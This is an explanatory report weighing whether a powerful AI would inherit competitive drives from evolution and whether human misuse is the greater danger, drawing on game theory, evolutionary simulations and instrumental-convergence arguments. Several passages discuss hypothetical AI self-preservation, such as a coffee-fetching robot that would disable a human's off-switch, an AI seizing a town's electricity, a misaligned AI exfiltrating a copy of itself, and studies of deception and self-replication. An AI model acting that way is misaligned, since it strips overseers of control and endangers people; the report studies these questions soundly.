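# Would a Powerful AI Inherit the Drives of Biological Evolution, and How Does That Threat Differ from People Training AI to Harm Others?

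## The two claims and the ideas needed to judge them

Humans compete for land, mates and status, stay loyal to their own groups, and sometimes kill members of other groups. Biologists trace much of this behaviour to natural selection, the change in a population that occurs when its members differ in traits they pass on and those traits affect how many copies of themselves they leave. An artificial intelligence (AI) has no such ancestry. Engineers produce it largely by adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit text. Computer scientists, biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a powerful AI would still behave as a rival to people, and whether that prospect deserves more worry than the people who might use AI to harm others.

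This report assesses two claims. The *motive claim* is that an AI without an evolutionary past would lack the competitive and violent motives that humans have. The *misuse claim* is that the main danger therefore comes from people who use AI, or train it, to do harm.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make both claims in one paragraph at the end of *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, an article in the journal PNAS Nexus that is mostly about whether anyone can fully control AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision). They write that evolutionary pressure and a common history left humans with drives such as survival and competition, which often lead to conflict. AI agents have no such biological or cultural history, so they most likely will not share those drives "unless explicitly programmed". They conclude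 that an AI is unlikely to form an intent to harm humanity by itself, and that "the primary risk arises from human misuse". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, had already made the two claims together in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

In an earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) are more guarded. They hold that AI has no innate need to survive, reproduce or seek resources, but add that AIs may develop some values or desires of their own, which people might not understand. The published conclusion leaves out this last point. It is a large concession, because a motive that nobody programmed, and that looks nothing like greed, could still lead an AI to act against people.

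The published paper gives thin support for the misuse claim, citing only a 2014 interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* records a quite different fear. Hawking expected a full AI to "take off on its own" and redesign itself, and thought that humans, with their slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete". Terrorists come up in the interview, but in connection with the internet.

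The rest of the article is also in some tension with these claims, because it offers a proof that misalignment is inevitable. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe an agent whose answers settle only if some chosen program stops. A procedure that could tell, for every agent, whether its answers will settle would solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists. This does not contradict the motive claim, since behaviour can be unpredictable without being hostile. But someone who thinks that nobody can guarantee what advanced AI will do needs a further argument for ranking human misuse as the greater threat.

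### Why neither claim settles the other

The motive claim is about what goes on inside an AI and where that came from. The misuse claim is about which of two dangers is larger. Inferring the misuse claim from the motive claim requires assuming that an AI without humanlike motives will do no great harm unless somebody directs it to, and many people who accept the motive claim reject that assumption. Either claim can be true while the other is false, so a person can accept both, either one, or neither.

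Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept both claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept something close to the motive claim but still regard the AI itself as the danger. On the book's website, *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy* gives the example of an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct to keep the robot out of a truck's path, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. Matter and energy also help with almost any task, so an AI could pursue them without being greedy, and its lack of greed wouldn't help people who need the same resources.

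Others reject both claims. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies to three biologists and AI scholars who warn of "Evolvable AI", meaning systems that copy themselves, vary, and evolve beyond anyone's control. Such systems would acquire their own evolutionary past, so the lack of a biological one would be little reassurance. The three also argue that deception already emerges from training and may soon give AIs leverage over humans. Boudry disagrees, arguing that a model can appear deceptive without having any interests of its own.

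The remaining position is that AIs would have competitive motives but people would still be the greater danger. It is the least familiar of the four positions, but it is coherent. A guard dog has a territorial drive of its own, but the owner who sets it on someone may still be the greater danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly matches this position. It includes the fear that some AI systems may become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace" and warns that control could be lost because people deliberately release highly agentic systems, but it doesn't rank human choices above the other causes.

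### Drives, goals, misuse and misalignment

A *drive* is a lasting motive, such as self-preservation or dominance, that shapes behaviour across many situations. Hunger, for example, leads a fox to look for food in a forest, a suburb or a cage. Boudry contrasts the "context-invariant drives" of evolved creatures with the narrow, context-dependent targets of machines; a chess program works toward checkmate only during a game. Boudry's account of evolved goals also includes a sense of self. The definition here leaves that out because researchers can observe whether a behaviour persists across situations without first deciding whether an AI has a self.

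A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. For the robot, coffee is the final goal and staying intact is an instrumental one. The thesis of *instrumental convergence* is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

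An instrumental goal can look like a drive from outside, but changing the circumstances can tell them apart. Suppose the coffee would arrive sooner if the robot wrecked itself on the last step. A robot that protects itself only to deliver the coffee will go ahead, while one with a drive to survive will hesitate or refuse. An experiment that doesn't vary the circumstances in this way can show that a robot protects itself, but not whether it does so because of an instrumental goal or a drive.

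*Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses or trains an AI to cause. The term is often defined more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reserves it for users who instruct an AI to cause harm against the developer's intent. That excludes a government that builds its own AI to persecute a minority. The wider definition includes this case, so it fits a dispute about people who train AI to harm others.

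*Misalignment* is an AI's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. These aims need not be hostile or amount to drives. Shah and colleagues add two other kinds of risk to misuse and misalignment. The first is mistakes, as when an AI that runs a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The second is structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. So even if someone proved that AIs will never have aims of their own, it would not follow that misuse is the main danger. The categories can also overlap, as when a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to smuggle out a copy of itself.

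An obedient AI can still be dangerous, although people sometimes treat obedience as a sign of safety. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that an AI able to overpower humanity would be catastrophic in the wrong hands because it would do what its operators wanted. They conclude that misalignment and misuse are both severe dangers, and that several current methods of making AI obedient plausibly raise the risk of misuse.

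### How a language model is made

Most of the systems in this dispute are language models, AIs that developers train first to predict text written mostly by people and then to be useful.

Developers first train the model to predict text, using an enormous collection of it. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. If the true next word had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The trained model continues whatever text it is given, whether that is the opening of a recipe or of a feud.

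Nothing in this stage rewards the model for surviving or for beating anyone. But to predict what a jealous or ambitious person will write next, a model has to learn a good deal about jealousy and ambition. This complicates the part of the motive claim that concerns culture. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues deny that AI has a cultural history, yet in the same preprint they tie everything a language model produces to training data that reflect human knowledge and values. A language model has no childhood or ancestors, but human culture supplies most of its material. Only experiments can show whether skill at depicting rivalry ever becomes a standing motive.

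The next stage is training by reward. Developers usually show the model examples of good answers, then let it produce its own and score each one. Some scores come from human approval and others from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because it uses only the score, it reinforces an answer that exploits a flaw in the scoring as strongly as one that solves the problem, if both get the same score.

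Finally, companies test the candidate versions and choose which to release. They also train new models on the outputs of old ones, a method called distillation, so traits can pass from one model to another. This is a kind of selection, but it is more like breeding than natural selection. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that developers select among parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

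### Four routes to competitive behaviour

Even if an AI inherits no drives from biological evolution, it could come to act competitively because competing helps it reach other goals, because selection among AI systems favors competitive ones, because it learns to compete from human text and rewards, or because people deliberately train it to. Each of these possibilities has to be judged on different evidence.

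The coffee robot illustrates the pursuit of other goals. The argument here is mainly theoretical, and readers can test it by asking what it assumes about an AI's goals and its ability to plan. Researchers can help check those assumptions by giving a model a task, arranging for a shutdown to interfere with it, and observing what the model does. The result applies to that model in that set-up and is weaker evidence about AIs that nobody has built yet.

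Studying selection among AI systems requires evolutionary theory and simulations in which programs vary, copy themselves and compete. A simulation can show what follows once those conditions hold. For them to hold in the real world, AIs would have to copy themselves without human help, and the more selfish variants would have to leave more copies. Observation is needed to establish whether this happens.

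Controlled experiments are strongest for studying the effects of training on human text and rewards, because researchers can train two models that differ in a single respect and compare them. The results are harder to interpret. A model that writes threats in a made-up scenario may be disposed to threaten people, or it may be continuing a story in which a threat comes next.

Hardly anyone doubts that deliberate training is possible, and the phrase "unless explicitly programmed" in the PNAS Nexus paper allows for it. Experiments can show how little effort it takes. Records of real incidents can show who tries it and what damage follows, though they leave out undetected cases. The two dangers can also overlap. Someone who trains an AI to spread and compete, then loses control of it, has misused AI and also produced a system that may later act in ways nobody intended.

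Surveys of experts bear on all four routes, but only indirectly: they record what informed people expect and how widely they disagree.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) systematically appraises the laboratory evidence. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the authors independently scored each study on whether it measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. The overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Self-preservation got the same grade. Autonomous replication, which matters most for selection, was graded "speculative"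 because the only two studies of it pointed in opposite directions. No study scored high on carrying over to real use.

This is modest support, and the sample probably leans towards striking positive results, since null results attract less attention. On the other hand, the studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues stress that weak experiments do not refute the theoretical arguments, which are a separate kind of evidence. Strong evidence about the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible to get, because no responsible researcher would create the real conditions. Their list is also narrower than the motive claim. It has no entry for rivalry, group loyalty or violence, and its closest entry is self-preservation.

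Judging the misuse claim requires comparing dangers, and the evidence for them is uneven. Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may look less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable. Misuse often has a simple cause, a person with a motive and a tool, and it can leave victims and court records. A count of documented cases would therefore tend to favour the misuse claim even if it is false for more powerful systems.

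## Evolutionary theory: why scarcity favours rivalry, and whether intelligence brings it along

The motive claim depends on the biological claim that people compete, take sides and fight because of the conditions in which their ancestors evolved. Biologists have built simple models of how this could have happened, and the details of those models show which conditions produce rivalry and whether intelligence is one of them.

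### Why scarcity can favour fighters

Suppose two animals arrive at the same piece of food. In the hawk–dove game, a standard model of such contests, each animal follows one of two rules. A hawk fights for the food. A dove gives way to a hawk and, on average, splits the food with another dove. The food adds V to an animal's fitness, and losing a fight costs C in injuries. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, give the average payoffs:

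| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose also that an injury does more harm than the food does good, so C is greater than V. In a population of doves, a single hawk takes every meal without a fight, so hawks spread. When nearly everyone is a hawk, the average fight leaves a hawk worse off, and a single dove does better by walking away with nothing. The population settles where the two rules do equally well. If *h* is the share of hawks, a hawk averages (1 − *h*)V + *h*(V − C)/2 and a dove averages (1 − *h*)V/2. Setting these equal gives *h* = V/C. If V were greater than C instead, the whole population would become hawks.

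If an injury lowers an animal's payoff by C = 10, then 20% of the animals are hawks when the food is worth V = 2, and 80% are when V = 8. Two hawks meet in 4% of encounters in the first case and 64% in the second. The average payoff, (1 − V/C)V/2, is 0.8 in both cases. The animals do no better on average when the food is worth four times as much, because the extra injuries cancel the gain.

Scarcity raises V, the amount the food adds to an animal's fitness. A well-fed animal can skip a meal that would determine whether a starving one breeds at all, so hunger can raise V from 2 to 8 for the same food.

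Scarcity doesn't always favour fighting. If a drought leaves only poor scraps, V falls and fighting over them makes less sense. Animals usually defend food most when it is moderately abundant, according to *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*. When food is very thin, the territory is too large to guard, and when it is plentiful, guarding it wastes time. Among primates, *Close encounters of the friendly kind* links contests between groups to rich clumps of food that one group can hold, and peace to food that is spread evenly. Among humans, *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* finds the most violence in productive environments for foragers, but in poor and patchy ones for farmers. Evolution favours fighting when the prize is valuable relative to the harm and effort of a fight, and when the winner can keep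 it.

Even then, selection often favours restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether this could benefit the individual snake as well as the species. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A win earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and each dangerous blow had a one-in-ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Their version of Hawk, which always attacked, lost an average of 19.5 points against other Hawks, while an animal that fled at the first dangerous blow gained an average of 19.5 against them. A strategy called Retaliator, which fought gently unless attacked, was stable against all the others.

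This could reverse if animals lost more by backing down. In the original set-up, an animal that retreated uninjured lost nothing, since it could try for a mate another day. Maynard Smith and Price then considered a species whose members fight only once in their lives, with all their reproduction depending on the outcome. When chances to reproduce are this scarce, retreating is as bad as being seriously injured, and all-out attack becomes the best strategy.

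Neither model includes intelligence. The animals need only follow a rule, pass it on, and leave more or fewer offspring because of it. They don't have to understand the contest, foresee its outcome or want anything. Trimmer and colleagues give the example of social spiders, which come in stable aggressive and docile types and aren't thought to be very intelligent. So far this supports the motive claim, because it separates rivalry from intelligence. But the models don't include biology either, so they would apply to anything that copies itself and competes for a prize.

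They also leave open what goes on inside the animal. Trimmer and colleagues point out that a population that is half hawks might consist of born hawks and born doves, animals that choose at random each time, or animals that judge what the food is worth and act accordingly. All three look the same until conditions change. If C = 2 and the value of the food suddenly drops from 1 to 0.5, the born hawks go on fighting and lose an average of 0.125 per encounter. The random choosers break even. The animals that judge each prize cut their fighting from half of encounters to a quarter and still gain 0.1875. Unlike these animals, which compete only when they stand to gain, a born hawk has something like a drive.

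### How loyalty and hostility could evolve together

Hawks fight for themselves, but tribal conflict is harder to explain, because a person who risks death for the group does so for everyone else's benefit. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) proposed an explanation and tested it in a computer simulation. They call this behaviour *parochial altruism*, meaning generosity towards one's own group combined with hostility towards outsiders.

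Each simulated person inherits two traits, being either altruistic or selfish and either parochial or tolerant, which makes four types. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, shared among all 26 members of the group. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so a selfish member always does better than an altruistic one in the same group. Tolerant people gain from trade and other peaceful dealings with tolerant people in other groups, while parochial people do not. Altruism and parochialism are therefore both handicaps on their own.

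War changes the result. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a simulation of 20 groups in which everyone starts out tolerant and selfish, and random mutation introduces the other types. Each generation, every group meets another. The more parochial people there are in either group, the more likely their meeting is to turn hostile. Only parochial altruists fight, because selfish people won't risk death for the group and tolerant people aren't hostile to outsiders. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters.

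Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters. A hostile meeting then leads to war 20% of the time. The stronger group wins 60% of these wars and the rest are draws. Each fighter in a war has a 14% chance of dying, and each survivor in a defeated group then has a 50% chance of dying. The winners' children replace the dead. The groups then share out benefits and reproduce, and a quarter of each group moves elsewhere. The simulation repeats this cycle 50,000 times.

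The population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike one, two-thirds of people are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. A population can stay in either condition for a very long time and then switch to the other in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. The warlike condition needs relatively little killing. War kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of an estimate for early humans based on archaeology and ethnography.

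A parochial altruist would still leave more offspring by switching to another type, even after accounting for the added risk that the group would be defeated. The trait persists because evenly matched groups tend to avoid war. Most wars are therefore between groups with many parochial altruists and groups with few, so the gains from winning go largely to other parochial altruists.

How much this explains about real people is uncertain. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that such genes exist, and that teaching and socialisation can redirect or even override human parochialism. In the simulation, larger groups and more migration make both war and parochial altruism rarer, because they even out the differences between groups. Choi and Bowles cite natural disasters and periodic shortages as the strongest correlates of war among foragers, but their simulation has no food supply, only a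 fixed number of places that the winners' children can fill. The simulation is best read as showing that group hatred *could* evolve without benefiting the individual who feels it.

Cooperation can also create scarcity or make it worse, even where the environment is not harsh. A group whose members work well together grows, needs more land and food, and so comes into conflict with its neighbours. The review *Intergroup conflict* calls this process "carrying-capacity stress".

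### When selection favours cooperation

Evolution produces cooperators as well as rivals, so knowing whether a mind evolved is not enough to tell whether it would be a rival. Biologists understand two of the main conditions for cooperation fairly well.

Kinship is one reason helping can evolve. A gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives who are likely to carry the same gene. According to the biologist William Hamilton's rule, helping evolves when *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *c* is the cost to the helper. If a favour has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, selection favours helping a full sibling, because *r* is one half and *r* × *b* is 2. Selection opposes helping a first cousin, because *r* is one eighth and *r* × *b* is only 0.5.

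The other is repeated dealings. Two unrelated animals can do each other a favour at every meeting, and each can stop if the other cheats. Let *w* be the chance that they meet again after each encounter. If both cooperate, each can expect a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A cheat gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation pays better when *w* is greater than *c*/*b*, which for the same favour as before means a chance above 25%. An animal that expects never to meet its partner again does not have this reason to cooperate.

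Selection can favour generosity without any war if relatives live close together or the same individuals meet often enough. Choi and Bowles deliberately gave their simulated people neither advantage. Mating and migration were random, so close kin did not cluster together, and nobody kept track of who had helped whom.

In all of these models, behaviour depends on the payoffs. Natural selection produces snakes that wrestle without injuring each other, animals that fight to the death, siblings that feed each other and groups that massacre their neighbours. We can't predict which of these a creature or machine will do from knowing only whether it evolved.

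### From evolved motives to harmless machines

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an early and influential version of the motive claim. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Zador and LeCun made much the same case four years later in Scientific American. With the steps spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

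1. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal.
2. That ability does not supply the goal. A being can be very clever and want nothing in particular.
3. Humans want to dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did.
4. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
5. Therefore an AI will not want to dominate anyone unless people give it that goal.

Pinker defends the third premise further in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues that because natural selection is inherently competitive, "reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources" in the human brain. On this view, people mistake the combination for a law of nature because they know only one highly intelligent species.

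Zador and LeCun suggest that if people had descended from elephants or orangutans, the link between intelligence and dominance would look much less natural. They write that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy or a ruling matriarch, while the males live more loosely and often fight for dominance, since only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

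The two essays differ over human misuse. Zador and LeCun think people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that even in the worst case "we will have only ourselves to blame". Pinker thinks a catastrophe from misuse is unlikely, because an evil genius would need a desire to commit pointless mass murder, great technical skill, and a team of perfectly loyal and competent accomplices, and would then have to avoid detection and bad luck. Pinker accepts the motive claim but doesn't worry much about either danger.

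Pinker's confidence also rested partly on his view in 2015 that AI was progressing slowly enough for engineers to add safeguards at every stage, as they had with table saws and cars. That view has not held up well. Estep (2026) reports in *Instrumental succession* that by May 2026 the AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that its developer, Anthropic, added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The numbered argument doesn't depend on slow progress, but the reassurance many readers took from it partly did.

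### Does selection for usefulness make AI submissive?

The argument has a gap at the fourth premise because, although AI systems did not go through *natural* selection, people select among them all the time. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, tries to close the gap by asking what people select for.

Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, starts from the fact that an organism must constantly rebuild itself from food and energy, and dies if it stops. Natural selection therefore gave organisms internal signals that steer them away from death. An animal spits out a bitter berry because earlier animals that swallowed bitter berries tended to die of poisoning. Fear, hunger and the urge to outrank rivals are signals of the same kind. An AI has no self-rebuilding process to protect. If the electricity fails, it stops until the data centre's staff get it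 running again.

Developers and users keep the AI systems that please them, and training by reward selects for pleasing behaviour faster. Heylighen concludes that this selection makes AI the opposite of selfish or dominant. The danger is that AI becomes servile and agrees with deluded or desperate users until they come to harm.

This argument is stronger than the earlier versions because it identifies a cause that works against rivalry, where they only pointed out that a cause of rivalry was missing. But selecting for a useful product doesn't always select for a docile character. Trimmer and colleagues describe experiments on quail that lived in groups. When breeders chose the individual birds that laid the most eggs, they unintentionally selected for aggression too, and the new groups did significantly worse than groups bred from the best-laying groups. This doesn't prove that choosing the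 most useful AI has a similar side effect, but it does show that the breeder's purpose alone doesn't determine the result. The result also depends on how the candidates achieve their scores, and whether they can do it at each other's expense.

Heylighen also gives a positive reason for trust. A language model learns from text by people who mostly write what their readers find acceptable, so it learns their values along with their facts. It will almost certainly complete "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation. Asked to maximise a paperclip factory's output, it will not suggest human flesh as a raw material. This is plausible for ordinary requests. Estep, who also rejects the idea that AI must behave like an evolved animal, compares the training text to a genome, because innate human behaviour is built into language and training passes it to the model. Estep takes this as a sign that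 models already share many human values, and attributes reports of models protecting themselves to mimicry of human examples. But if a model that never evolved can learn kindness from human text, it can also learn rivalry.

Heylighen's reply to the theory of instrumental goals is less convincing. He argues that no agent could work out everything that might help or hinder a single overriding goal, because the possibilities multiply too fast. A chess game with 30 options at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible courses. But chess programs beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of these. Similarly, an agent could notice that someone is about to switch it off without listing every possible obstacle to its goal.

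Heylighen concedes at the end that if AI agents could copy themselves with variation, selection might come to favour the versions that spread best, and these could begin competing with people for electricity. Heylighen therefore advises against giving agents the power to replicate. The reassurance holds only as long as people select AI for its usefulness.

### What the argument establishes

The first two premises are hard to fault. The hawk–dove game supports them because rivalry can evolve in it without any intelligence. The definition of intelligence also doesn't include a wish to rule. Anyone who says a sufficiently clever machine must want power because it is clever has made the mistake Pinker describes.

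The step from premises 3 and 4 to the conclusion is the weak one. It has the form "natural selection caused this trait in humans, AI has not undergone natural selection, so AI lacks the trait", which is valid only if nothing else can cause the trait. Zador and LeCun list the ability to fly among nature's adaptations, alongside horns and claws, yet aircraft fly without having evolved. Someone might answer that engineers meant aircraft to fly, whereas no sensible engineer would build a machine to dominate people. The dispute should then be about whether competitive behaviour can arise when nobody intended it. The coffee-fetching robot that avoids trucks and the aggressive quail are both reasons to think it can.

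The animal comparisons are good evidence against the claim that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate, because a single clear counterexample refutes it. The contrast between male and female elephants is the most useful. The two sexes share a species, a habitat and nearly all their genes, so a large difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain the difference in fighting. They do differ in what they gain from it, since a male who wins fights can father many more calves, while a female gains no comparable advantage from fighting other females. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that musth, the periodic frenzy of male elephants, may benefit males by frightening off rivals.

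But the same comparison undermines the third premise. Female elephants evolved by natural selection just as the males did. If they don't seek dominance, then an evolutionary past doesn't guarantee the motive, and the absence of such a past can't be what prevents it. Pinker remarks that prophets of doom rarely imagine an AI developing "along female lines". Perhaps they should, but female minds evolved too, and they lack the alpha-male psychology because they faced a different set of rewards.

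We can learn very little about machines from a few mammals. Humans, elephants and orangutans inherited hormones, hunger and fear of death from common ancestors, so they are not independent trials of what intelligence does. Estep lists things that all these animals have and present AI systems lack, including inevitable death, a drive to reproduce and the need to compete for mates. Without these, AI lacks some familiar causes of rivalry, which supports the motive claim, but it is also unlike any animal in the sample. A biologist who had studied only mammals would have little basis for predicting how an ant colony behaves, even though ants, unlike AI, also evolved.

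## Theory of goals: why a machine might compete without having evolved

In evolutionary models, animals and people compete because competitors left more descendants. The theory of instrumental goals applies even to a single agent that leaves no descendants. It holds that such an agent would often have reason to protect itself and gather resources, almost regardless of what it was trying to achieve.

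### From a harmless goal to self-protection

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues hold almost the reverse, that AIs will lack such drives "unless explicitly programmed", so the two sides disagree about what happens by default. In the vocabulary used here, Omohundro's drives are instrumental goals, because each serves some other goal.

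The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the thesis into its usual form in 2012. As Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, lists them, Bostrom's shared instrumental goals are survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal and chooses actions by predicting how well they will serve it.
2. Whatever the goal is, the agent can usually do more for it later if it is still running, still has the goal, and has more knowledge and resources.
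3. Securing these things therefore raises the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
4. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, even if their final goals have nothing in common.

Bostrom also assumes that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent ultimately wants, a claim known as the *orthogonality thesis*. Pinker's argument for the motive claim uses nearly the same premise, but Bostrom goes on to ask which means would be useful for almost any goal a machine might have.

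In a 2019 Facebook argument, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a worked example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1% chance of interfering. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is the best action however small the chance of interference, even though, as Russell stresses, the robot has "no built-in survival instinct".

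The example depends on there being no penalty for pressing the button. If pressing it carries a penalty *c*, the coffee is worth *V*, and the chance of interference is *p*, the robot does better by pressing only when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. With the numbers above, a penalty of 0.02 would be enough to protect the human. The robot presses the button without any hostility toward the human, because its objective gives the human's life a value of zero.

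### Conflict without greed

Agents can come into conflict over resources in the same way. Suppose a town has 100 megawatts of electricity, and its homes and hospital need 60. An AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible has a use for all 100, because each extra megawatt lets it calculate faster. The town can keep its 60 only if something stops the AI from taking them. The AI has a reason to take the electricity even if it doesn't enjoy owning it or resent the hospital.

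Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, points out that people destroy ant colonies when they build suburbs, although they don't hate ants. This example shows that indifference can be deadly when one side is far stronger, but not that an AI would be indifferent or become that strong.

The conflict over electricity also depends on the goal. An AI that has to find a million digits by Friday might need 10 megawatts, which the town can spare. Scarcity depends on demand as well as supply, so a goal with no upper limit can make almost any supply scarce.

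One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way if anyone asked for something else, so each friend has complete power over the pizza. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

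### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Bostrom's thesis refers vaguely to "a wide range" of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the thesis precise enough to prove something.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes at random from the same distribution, ignoring ties. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on let the agent choose among 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

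Turner and colleagues use a slightly different count that doesn't require a random draw. An agent that values shutdown at 4 and the other three outcomes at 1, 2 and 3 shuts down. But there are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six, so the agent stays on in the other 18. Roughly, they prove that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then at least as many of these reassignments favour the action with more options as favour the other, whatever numbers we start with.

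They define an agent's *power* in a situation as, roughly, how well it could do there on average across many possible goals. If the values in the small example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that shuts down gets 0.5 on average, while one that stays on and picks the best of three outcomes gets 0.75. Staying on gives the agent more power in this sense, even though it controls nobody.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen forever, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid immediate death under most ways of assigning rewards, including many unrelated to the game's score. Designers often model a robot's shutdown in the same way, as a state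 the robot cannot leave.

The theorem has several limits:

- It covers agents that choose perfectly. Trained systems seldom do in complicated environments.
- The agent's world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- It doesn't cover rivalry. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.
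- Counting reassignments tells us what an AI will probably do only if all of them are about equally likely to be its real goal.

The last limit matters most, because trained systems do not get their goals by a random draw. Most arrangements of letters are gibberish, but newspapers are readable because writers and editors choose the letters. Developers also choose what to reward, and they can reward a system for shutting down when asked. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, later complained that both sides of the 2019 argument had missed the real issue of how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best policy or that a system will learn to seek it.

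The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the counting itself in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has five distinct final outcomes and staying on still has three, a random draw favours Dreamland in five cases out of eight. The same reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive now implies that most agents would choose Dreamland.

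An obvious reply is that a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as one outcome and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states, because we would first have to know which differences the agent cares about, which requires knowing something about its goals. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't affect the coffee robot example, because there we know the goal and can calculate the best action directly.

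Thorstad also doubts that a well-behaved agent is merely lucky to have good values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Naming more crimes adds ways the helper could have turned out bad, but doesn't make that outcome more likely. This argument is persuasive where upbringing or training has shaped the relevant values. It is weaker for situations that training never covered, because nobody yet knows whether the good values will carry over to them.

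### What is worth having and what is worth pursuing

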